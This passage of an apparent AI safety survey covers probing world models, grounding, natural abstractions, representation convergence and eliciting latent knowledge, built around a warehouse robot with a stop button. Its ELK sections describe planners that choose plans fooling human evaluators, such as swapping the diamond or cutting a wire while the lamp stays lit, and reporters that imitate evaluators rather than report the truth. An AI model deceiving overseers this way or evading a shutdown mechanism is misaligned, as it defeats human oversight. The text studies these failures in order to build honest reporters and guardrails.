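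The results for drag show how misleading a probe can be. In recordings with frequent contact, a drag probe on the model that received and predicted every sensor reading achieved an $R^2$ of only 0.12. Yet when drag increased, that model predicted shorter free slides, at almost exactly the right rate ($S=1.04$). The probe did better on free slides, but still well short of what the raw readings allowed. Another model had extra training targets that made drag almost perfectly readable on the same slides, but it wrongly predicted longer slides for higher drag. A guardrail built on this second model would therefore read drag accurately and still forecast its effect incorrectly.

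A planner compares actions, so it also needs the predicted difference between two actions to depend on the variable. Tan and colleagues tested this by comparing a push with no push for objects of different mass, using models that also received the object's position and velocity. Extra training targets raised the readout of mass from 0.10 to 0.48, and $S$ for the difference between the actions rose from 0.05 to 0.23. But the error in the predicted difference didn't fall. It went from 0.68 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 corresponds to predicting no difference.

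They then froze the model with the extra targets and trained new prediction heads on it. A head trained to predict future latent states had an error of 0.34, while a head trained to predict the difference between the two actions had an error of 0.19. Both heads used the same latent state, so a good part of the error came from how the predictor had learned to use it. For the wire, the equivalent would be to train on the difference between pressing the button and leaving it alone.

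### What the planner acts on

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, a 2025 workshop paper, connects a world model's internal state to behavior. DreamerV3 needs its recurrent memory when the right action depends on something it saw earlier. The study used an optimization method to search for small subnetworks, called circuits, that preserve the agent's performance. It found that memory is sparse and that a small subset of the parameters is sufficient to control goal-directed behavior. This is closer to the planner's question than a probe is, because it tests whether the agent still succeeds. But a circuit that is sufficient on ordinary tasks may leave out things the full agent would use in an unusual situation, such as an attempt to shut it down.

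For physical variables, the available evidence is indirect. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modifies the training of a LeWorldModel-style system so that the robot's action must be recoverable from the change between successive latent states. The paper tests this system on a task in which a gripper moves a cube to a target position. The table gives the correlation between a nonlinear probe's readings and the true values, along with the planning success rate. Yaw is rotation around the vertical axis.

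| Model | Cube position | Gripper yaw | Cube yaw | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 0.971 | 0.927 | 0.904 | 57.3% |
| Sub-JEPA | 0.973 | −0.084 | 0.038 | 62.7% |
| LeWorldModel | 0.885 | −0.100 | −0.076 | 64.1% |
| Delta-JEPA | 0.997 | −0.073 | 0.232 | 79.3% |

Angles were by far the most readable in PLDM, which had the lowest success rate. Delta-JEPA had the highest success rate, although probing its latent states revealed nothing useful about the gripper's yaw. The task is about where the cube ends up, so a planner can apparently succeed without a readable angle.

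The four models differ in several ways, so the table can't show which variables their planners relied on. A direct test would be to edit one variable in the latent state and check whether the planner's action changes. None of these studies reports that test for a physical variable.

### Grounding the latent state in measurements

Engineers can also use labels earlier, while the world model is still training, so that they know where to find a variable afterwards. This is called grounding. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, applied it to LeWorldModel. Their system, PSG-JEPA, adds two terms to the loss:

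$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{JEPA}}+0.1\,(\mathcal L_{\text{static}}+\mathcal L_{\text{dynamic}}).$$

The static term trains a small network, called a head, to predict the robot's joint angles, its gripper state, and the gripper's position and orientation from a single latent state. The dynamic term trains a second head to predict from two latent states how far each joint moved between them. The errors of both heads also train the encoder, which pushes it to represent these quantities in an accessible form.

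On the cube task, a probe's correlation with the gripper's yaw was at most 0.11 in LeWorldModel and 0.98 with grounding. The linear correlation for joint angles rose from 0.71 to 0.83. After five passes through the training data, a planner using the grounded latent states succeeded in 95.0% of trials, compared with 80.7% for LeWorldModel, which reached 89.7% after 100 passes. Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned both encoders to control a physical two-armed robot in three tabletop tasks, such as pouring water. The average success rate was 79.3% with grounding and 60.0% without it.

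These gains did not simply follow from better readout of the state, as Yan and colleagues' tests of each term show:

| Training on the cube task | Mean correlation for the robot's state | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.68 | 80.7% |
| Static term only | 0.93 | 81.3% |
| Dynamic term only | 0.69 | 93.3% |
| Both terms | 0.94 | 95.0% |

The static term made the robot's state readable but hardly improved planning, while the dynamic term did the reverse. Writing objectives about named variables therefore requires the static term, though a developer interested only in task performance could almost do without it.

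The planner in this experiment was a trained network that maps the current and goal latent states to an action without using the world model's dynamics. The success rates therefore provide little evidence about guardrails on predicted states. Yan and colleagues tested the dynamics separately and found that the prediction error after 30 steps on the cube task was 67% lower than LeWorldModel's. But they measured each model's error in its own latent space, so the comparison is only approximate.

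*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests grounding with a planner that does use predicted states. Its model must recover both the robot's action and the full physical state from two successive latent states. The planner then works as LeWorldModel's does. These are the success rates:

| Task | LeWorldModel | Action recovery only | Action recovery and physical state |
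|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 87% | 94% | 100% |
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 86% | 63% | 85% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 96% | 83% | 98% |
| Moving a cube | 74% | 85% | 87% |

Adding state labels gave better results than action recovery alone in all four tasks, but the full method clearly beat LeWorldModel in only two. The LeWorldModel figures come from its original paper, which reported 74% on the cube task. Zhang and colleagues got 64% for it under a somewhat different test, so differences of a few percentage points between papers mean very little.

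Some variables are easier to label than others. PSG-JEPA's labels take almost no effort to collect, because a robot logs its own joint angles at every step. The full physical state also includes objects such as the cube. A simulator supplies their positions automatically, but in a warehouse someone would need to install a tracking system or annotate images. None of these studies measures how many labels a variable needs, since Yan and colleagues varied the planner's training data but not the number of grounding labels.

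Choosing the wrong label can also make planning worse. Delta-JEPA normally recovers the action. When Zhang and colleagues had it recover the change in fingertip position instead, planning success on the two-jointed arm fell from 81% to 65%. When it recovered the change in joint angles, success was 80%.

The warehouse robot's logs contain no labels for the wire, so someone would have to test the wire. Cut wires would also be too rare to affect the average loss much, so the engineer would have to add many examples of them, or give them more weight, to make the encoder represent the difference between a cut wire and an intact one.

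A grounding head is a candidate for the function $g$ that reads a named variable from the latent state. Yan and colleagues discard the grounding heads after training because their planner doesn't need them. An engineer building a guardrail would keep the head and apply it to predicted states. PSG-JEPA trains its heads only on encodings of real images, so she should train hers on predicted states too.

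### More abstract variables

Nearly all the variables in these studies are positions, angles or velocities, with a few forces and material properties. One of Yan and colleagues' planning environments contains two buttons that the robot has to set correctly, but their probes covered only the robot's own state and actions on the cube task. None of the studies tests whether a latent state represents that an operator can still intervene. The closest work trains classifiers on latent states to flag failures such as collisions, which is a different and easier problem.

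In 2022, McGrath and colleagues probed the neural network of AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, for more abstract concepts that human chess players use, including king safety and whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Many became decodable as the network learned to play, although nobody had trained it on them. Like an operator's ability to intervene, a mating threat is a fact about what another agent could do.

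In 2023, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people might not have. They looked for directions in the network that separated AlphaZero's chosen lines of play from inferior ones, then kept those that were absent from human games and that they could teach to another network. The concepts had no names, so four grandmasters learned them from moves in example positions rather than from definitions. The grandmasters afterwards solved more puzzles of the same kind.

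AlphaZero is an easier case than a latent world model. It receives the exact position and the rules of the game, so its network doesn't have to learn what a move does. McGrath and colleagues could also get their labels from a chess program, which can check every legal reply for checkmate.

No comparable program can determine whether an operator can still stop a robot. That depends on the button and the wire, and on whether someone is watching, understands what the robot is doing and can reach the button in time. The operator's ability to stop the robot is like stiffness in Tan and colleagues' simulation, which doesn't appear in any single image and becomes apparent only on contact. An engineer could collect labels by holding drills in which operators try to stop the robot under different conditions, but each drill would label only the moment when it took place, and someone would have to restart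 the robot afterwards.

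## Do learned models and people arrive at the same concepts?

Each drill gives an engineer one label for whether an operator can stop the robot. If the latent state of the robot's model already contains something close to the human concept, a few labels may be enough for a probe to find it. Otherwise, the probe will fit the labels with some other pattern, which may not match the concept outside the drills.

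### What human values refer to

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described the underlying difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People value trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, rather than the sights and sounds from which they infer these things. Statisticians call an inferred quantity a latent variable, so human values are a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world. An AI that tries to serve those values has a different model, which may not contain the same variables.

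People also care about the true values of these variables, whatever they believe about them. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, she ranks that world as highly as the others. If she sees mass graves in a news report and gives that world a low rank, the AI may conclude that she wants killings kept out of the news. Asking her to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve this, because she can't predict all their effects, and some actions may not fit into her model at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

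Some latent variables in a person's model correspond to nothing in the world. For example, she may value the happiness of ghosts. If an AI adopts her model, it will make worse predictions, but if it uses a more accurate model, it will have no variable for her value to refer to. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the ones in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

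A milder version of this problem arises in the warehouse. Suppose the supervisor has never thought about the wire and takes "I can stop the robot" to mean that she can reach the button. In a model that represents the wire, her concept could correspond either to her being able to reach the button or to the fact that pressing it would halt the motors. Every label she gives fits both as long as the wire is intact.

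Wentworth considers trees a more hopeful case. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that the same pattern occurs in many places on Earth, and that examining one tree gives information about others, which is useful to anyone making predictions.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalizes from the trees. It combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

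The first claim is that the world can be summarized well. A one-kilogram parcel contains roughly $10^{26}$ atoms, but a forklift driver across the warehouse only needs its position, size and weight. Nearly everything else about the atoms makes no difference at that distance. The second claim is that many kinds of learner find the same summaries, even if they differ in design and training. The third is that ordinary human concepts are among these summaries.

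An engineer can find a human concept in a model's latent state only if the model has learned that concept. AlphaZero's network contained useful chess concepts that grandmasters had to learn from examples, so a model can learn useful concepts that people lack. Conversely, people may care about a distinction that barely improves prediction, such as whether a visitor has permission to enter the warehouse.

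### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, looked for conditions that guarantee one agent's concept can be expressed in another's terms. Their agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They assign the same probability to every combination of observations, but may explain those observations with different latent variables.

A latent variable $\Lambda$ mediates between the observations if they are independent once its value is known:

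$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

A latent variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant if either observation alone is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda'=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. For two well-separated portions of gas in a container at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent. A measurement of either portion gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion carry almost no information about those in the other.

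The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. For any fixed value of Bob's mediator, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. The redundant variable therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's mediator, which makes it a function of that mediator.

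If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so it is a function of whatever mediator Bob uses. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice can't get this guarantee under weaker conditions, assuming that her latent mediates and that Bob may use any mediator. Bob could use $X_1$ itself, which is a mediator because nothing about $X_1$ remains uncertain once he knows it. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too, which is the redundancy condition. A weaker condition could be enough only if Alice knew something more about Bob, for instance that he has too little memory to store all of $X_1$.

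### A biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell work through an approximate case. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Once the bias is known, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly. The median of a batch is whichever side came up more often. Carol knows the first batch's median from its flips and can nearly always guess it from the second batch, so that median is approximately redundant.

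The error is how uncertain Carol remains about the first median after seeing only the second batch. It averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A rough estimate gives almost the same number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.03$, so the median is in doubt only for coins within 0.03 of fair. These coins make up 6% of the possibilities, and each leaves up to one bit of uncertainty, so the estimate is about 0.06 bits.

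The theorem then bounds the uncertainty about the median for someone who knows only the bias:

$$H(\text{median}\mid\text{bias})\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}=0+2\times0.058\approx0.12\text{ bits}.$$

The factor of 2 allows for an error in each batch. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, the bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits, and by direct calculation the true value is about 0.04. Without knowing the bias, the uncertainty is a full bit. Someone who thinks only in terms of bias can therefore translate Carol's "mostly heads" with little loss. But that loss is an average over coins, and for a nearly fair coin the translation is close to a guess.

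### From the coin to the warehouse

The theorem can help even with a human concept that isn't a natural latent, as long as the concept is redundant and the robot's latent state mediates. Suppose two cameras both show the stop button. The button's position is redundant because either video reveals it. If the latent state mediates, meaning it accounts for everything the two videos have in common, and the model's predictions match the engineer's, then the latent state must determine whether the button is down.

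The wire behind the panel fails this test because neither camera shows it. But suppose the staff press the button every morning, and Monday's and Tuesday's recordings each show whether the robot stopped. If the wire hasn't changed in between, either recording reveals its condition. Whatever state the model carries from one day to the next must then determine the wire's condition, provided that state mediates between the recordings. The theorem could therefore apply to a hidden variable if routine checks reveal its value in both recordings.

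These premises are hard to meet. MuZero doesn't predict images, so it can't match anyone's predictions about them. An encoder that drops a small button from its latent state no longer mediates between the two videos. The error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but they assume that the agents' predictions match exactly. An engineer's predictions will always differ a little from a neural network's, and a small difference can sometimes break the translation.

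Even when the premises hold, the theorem proves only that a translation exists. It gives no method for finding a natural latent in 192 numbers, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

Also, no one has proved that "the operator is in control" is a natural latent, and a simplified version suggests that it may not be. In this version, the operator is in control if she is watching and the wire is intact. One recording shows the operator and another shows a test of the wire. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so she is in control a quarter of the time and the initial uncertainty about control is 0.81 bits. A recording of her asleep removes all the uncertainty, but a recording of her watching leaves one bit, because control then depends on the wire. On average, either recording alone leaves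 0.5 bits. The theorem's bound is $0.5+0.5=1$ bit, which is more than the initial uncertainty and so guarantees nothing.

A better bound wouldn't help. The two recordings are independent, so a model with no latent variable satisfies the mediation condition while containing no information about control. Other observations might do better, but a concept that combines several unrelated facts is unlikely to satisfy redundancy, since one observation seldom reveals them all.

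### How much do trained networks agree?

Whether learners converge in practice is an empirical question, and Wentworth and Lorell think that they largely do. They point out that babies learn words from a few examples, that researchers find human concepts inside neural networks, and that separately trained networks can often be merged. They also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, according to which neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

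Huh and colleagues tested whether vision models and language models represent the same items similarly, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many items appeared in both lists of ten. The lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

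*Back into Plato's Cave*, by Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), repeated the test with much larger collections. With 1,024 pictures, a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbors, against about 1% by chance. With 15 million, they shared 0.8%. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbors in both models are the few other cars available. In a large one, its neighbors in the vision model can be cars in the same pose, while its neighbors in the language model can be captions that name the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbors in the larger collections.

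The drop is at least partly an effect of scale, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A picture's ten nearest neighbors out of 15 million lie much closer to it than its ten nearest out of 1,024, so the larger test measures agreement about finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues found that the score stayed stable when they let the number of neighbors grow to 1% of the collection. On both accounts, vision and language models agree about broad categories but much less about details.

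A separate dispute concerns the overall layout of the representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which pictures and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

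After the correction, the correlation between language ability and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the layout of all the items at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

Shi and colleagues object that applying the correction to the best score over all pairs of layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in CKA kept its sign, so they consider convergence in the overall layout an open question.

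Results for newer language models depend on the test data. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models with better reasoning-test scores did not agree more with vision models, contrary to the earlier trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) recovered the trend in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* by using careful captions written by people. With these captions, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general-knowledge exam across 21 language models. The correlation was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.26, which was not statistically significant, with short synthetic ones. The share of common neighbors rose above 30% with good captions, still well below the roughly 50% for two models of the same kind.

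*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, a 2026 paper, calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". That seems fair for broad categories, but a safety rule may depend on a very small difference. Two photographs of the same warehouse aisle, one with the button up and one with it down, are probably close neighbors in any of these models. Two models could agree on every image's neighbors even if neither represents the button's position.

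### Translating without a dictionary

If models arrange their concepts alike, we should be able to match those concepts without labels. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) does this for text encoders, which turn passages of text into vectors. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one encoder's vectors into another's without using any passage encoded by both. In one test with 8,192 candidate passages, the translated vector was closest to the correct passage's vector 99% of the time. Without translation, the correct passage ranked around 4,169th on average, which is no better than chance.

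A similar translation from a language model to a robot's world model would be very useful, because people could then look up the robot's features by name. But vec2vec's encoders all work on text, where agreement is strongest. Vision and language models agree little on details, so a translation between them might find the feature for "forklift" but not the one for a button's position.

### Convergence on the world or on human data

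Models may agree because they learn from people rather than because the world has natural summaries. People photograph and describe what interests them, so a vision model and a language model trained on these photographs and captions could inherit the same human categories. Koepke and colleagues consider the broad agreement "expected from overlapping internet data".

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports strong agreement between vision and language models trained on separate collections of data, and finds that the agreement reflects subtle distinctions people also make. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that the models have seen the same files, but human influence could still explain the agreement because people produced both collections.

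Models may also be similar because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA similarity of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between untrained ones. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their architecture or the inputs. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. The comparison doesn't justify that conclusion, because training could replace similarity due to design with a smaller amount due to learning, and CKA also tends to give wide networks high scores by chance.

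World models that learn from video offer a partial test, since their training data needn't include words, though people still choose what to film. Gröger and colleagues found that two large video encoders shared more neighbors with more capable language models, while smaller video encoders showed no clear trend. The main encoders had been fine-tuned on clips labelled with human actions, but versions without this fine-tuning gave similar results. Koepke and colleagues found only a slight upward trend for video and none for audio.

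*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the warehouse robot. It trained latent world models on five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and pushing a block. The models had the same kind of predictor but used different fixed, pretrained vision encoders. Over ten passes through the data, the predictors using three types of transformer encoder (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) came to share more neighbors with a reference model. The predictor using ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed far from the rest.

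Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They trained small networks to convert between the two and left everything else unchanged. The joined models then had to plan in two of the tasks:

| First half | Second half | Success in the maze | Success in the wall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
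| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The maze results suggest that the predictors learned compatible information about movement, although the converters may explain part of the result. In the wall task, almost all performance was lost when MAE provided the first half. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker planning in that task, since a converter can't supply information that the first half never computed.

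This experiment can't separate the world's influence from that of human data. All the predictors learned the same tasks, and all their encoders had already learned from images that people collected. The experiment also compares models only with one another. Two robots could represent their surroundings in compatible ways and still lack a feature that matches a person's idea of a stop button.

If human data explains most of the convergence, a model that learns mainly from robot experience will share fewer concepts with people than today's language models do. If the structure of the world explains it, such a model should still represent objects, contacts and perhaps buttons. In either case, concepts such as permission or being in charge are the least likely to carry over, because they depend heavily on what people say and write, which a language model can learn from but a warehouse robot's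 recordings may contain almost none of.

Researchers could test this directly by training world models on recordings from robots that move at random, using encoders never trained on images chosen by people. They could then check whether reading out human concepts takes fewer labels than reading out arbitrary variables of similar complexity. None of these studies has run this test.

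## Can a system be trained to report what its world model knows?

A robot's world model may represent a fact its operators care about in features none of them would recognize. An engineer could train the system to answer questions such as "Is the wire intact?" instead of searching the latent state for those features. Alignment researchers call the problem of getting a system to report such facts eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Here "latent" means hidden from the people asking, and "knowledge" means, roughly, that the model's predictions depend on the fact in the right way.

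### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem. In its example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The AI plans using a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating.

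Some action sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show an old picture, and the resulting video would look perfect. The predictor can get that video right only if its computation reflects the tampering, so the information people need is somewhere inside the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output, called a reporter, to the predictor. The reporter would answer questions using the predictor's internal computation. They would train it on videos of a weak AI operating the vault, where people can tell what happened and label the videos with correct answers. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly when a stronger AI does something that nobody can follow.

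Two kinds of reporter, a direct translator and a human simulator, would answer every training question correctly. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and converts its coordinates into the person's terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to compute what a person watching that video would conclude. If a robber takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. A planner that relies on the human simulator will again favor plans that fool people.

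Suppose a lamp beside the stop button in the warehouse lights when the wire is intact, and the supervisor labels recordings by looking at the lamp. One reporter might compute its answer from the features that represent the wire, and another from those that represent the lamp. Their answers agree until the robot considers a plan that cuts the wire and leaves the lamp lit.

### Better data and penalties

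Christiano and colleagues first tried to rule out the human simulator with better training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then label the recording herself. If the camera software had a hundred flaws, she might exploit one the observers didn't check, and a reporter that imitates the observers would give the wrong answer. But a reporter that imitates someone who checks all hundred would give the right answer, even though it would still miss any trick that depends on physics no human understands.

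AI assistants could help people understand more, but a predictor may acquire knowledge through training more efficiently than assistants can explain it. People could also adopt whichever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, that model has no variable for diamonds, so the people using it can label only the videos.

The alternative is to add a penalty to the training loss that favors the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers:

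| Penalty on | Why it might favor the direct translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor represents the world very differently, translation is even more complex |
| Computation | The translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made | Human reasoning about the training examples may be cheap to imitate |
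| Use of the predictor's final results | The simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last | It may be clear early on that a person will be fooled, before it is clear whether a theft will happen |
| Working with many predictors | The simulator reads only the video, so it works with almost any predictor | A bad reporter can check which predictor it is attached to and give nonsense for all others |
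| Inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator treats two nearly identical thefts differently if people can detect only one | A bad reporter can learn to make its answers look consistent |

Christiano and colleagues rejected a method as soon as they could describe one plausible case that defeated it, so their counterexamples show that each penalty can fail, but not how often it would. They were more hopeful about penalties on computation than on complexity. They couldn't tell whether ontology identification accounted for 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

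### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its three kinds of node represent facts about the world, the agent's decisions and the utility that training rewards. Arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides.

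In the paper's main example, an AI answers questions about the weather. It receives a question $Q$ and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, then chooses an answer $D$. Sunshine, $Y$, affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so they can't base a reward on it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from $Y$ to the utility $U$.

An answer is truthful if it matches the world, so that $D=Y$. It is honest if it matches the agent's best guess. With $P_A$ for the probabilities in the agent's own model and $o$ for what the agent observes, the answer $y$ is honest if

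$$P_A(Y=y\mid o)\ge P_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible value }\hat y.$$

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on assistants to call offside. If the assistants are right 99% of the time and he follows them, he is honest even when they are wrong. If the assistants are always right but he believes someone has bribed them, he may overrule them and make an honest mistake.

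Honesty and truthfulness coincide when the agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough that its model closely matches the real world. Given those observations, the true answer has probability 1 in the real world. A close enough model gives it a probability above one half, so it is the agent's best guess.

This part of the theory fits a warehouse robot badly. The robot's observations may not show whether a hidden wire is intact. The proof also assumes that an answer affects the reward only directly, whereas people would want a report about the wire so that they can act on it. And if the robot's model assigns a 60% chance to the wire being intact, its honest best guess is "intact", but a supervisor would want to know about the 40% chance that it isn't. Developers could instead ask for probabilities and use a reward that makes reporting one's actual probability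 the best policy. But calculating such a reward requires knowing the true outcome, which developers can't observe.

The next two results concern the evaluator, the person or mechanism that checks the answers. Suppose the lamp stays lit on cold mornings even when the wire is cut, and that this happens in 2% of the training examples. An honest reporter matches 98% of the evaluator's labels, but a reporter that predicts the lamp matches all of them if the robot can recognize those mornings. Friedl and colleagues prove that whenever an evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the maximum reward is dishonest.

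The impossibility theorem covers the case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Suppose the lamp works perfectly throughout training but could fail in some other situation. Consider two goals,

$$U=1\ \text{if the answer is the best guess about } Y,\qquad \tilde U=1\ \text{if the answer matches the evaluator.}$$

In every training situation, the same answers are best for both goals, so an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ gets full reward. A training strategy that may return any agent that performs perfectly in training may therefore return this one, however many perfect labels from the same situations it uses. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy based only on behavior can guarantee an honest agent.

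The proof is short because its premise, that the strategy is indifferent between agents that do equally well, already contains most of the conclusion. A strategy isn't indifferent if it reliably prefers simpler or faster reporters, or if its feedback depends on the agent's internal state. But Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so a helpful bias in gradient descent doesn't count unless someone has established that it exists. The theorem also rules out only certainty of getting an honest agent, so a method that produced one 99.9% of the time would be consistent with it.

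Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, so the difficulty exists even if ontology identification is complete. Differing ontologies create a more basic problem, because the definition of honesty needs a probability for $Y$ in the agent's model. If a single latent state represents both the cut wire and the intact one, the model may have no variable to which "Is the wire intact?" could refer.

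### Reading a language model's internal state

Since the theorem leaves room for methods that use internal states, language models are a natural place to try them. Early work used probes. In 2022, Burns and colleagues searched without labels for a feature in language models that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method and a related one failed to generalize in very basic ways. In 2024, Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that probes could usually recover the right answer.

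Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use the model's own vocabulary in place of labels. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a vector $h$ that successive layers update. After the last layer, multiplying this vector by a matrix $W_U$ gives a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ affects the final vector at the same position $t$ and at later positions $t'$, averaged over a thousand prompts:

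$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while mentally evaluating $3^2-2$. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in later layers and then "seven", although neither number appeared in the output.

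Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these vectors control what the model reports. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the vector for the chosen item, such as soccer, with the vector for another, such as rugby. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers then split the model's full representation of each concept into a part made of a few lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from changing the lens vectors in other layers, swapping it had no effect. According to Anthropic, which develops Claude, the model still interacted normally when this set of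 representations was blocked, but it lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

The lens can reveal things that a model leaves out of its output. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". This is useful to an auditor, but the lens falls short of solving ELK in several ways.

A model can use a fact that doesn't appear in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" wasn't among the top lens readings. It did appear when they asked which part of speech would come next. A concept can also appear in the lens without the model believing that it applies. Concepts appeared more often when the model was told to ignore them than when they weren't mentioned, so "cut" among the lens readings might mean that the model believes the wire is cut, or just that it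 is processing the possibility. And the lens is defined by what a model tends to say, so if a model has learned to say what its evaluators would conclude, the lens may show their conclusion. None of the experiments described here checks whether the lens gives true answers to questions the evaluators would get wrong.

### Finding gliders without naming them

ARC has pursued a method that needs neither labels for the hidden fact nor a model that uses words. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps.

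In a thought experiment, scientists who know nothing about the rules have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists observe this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They suspect that something travels from A to B. They train a model to predict the sensor readings, and the model happens to work by filling a grid at random, running the rules and reading the two cells.

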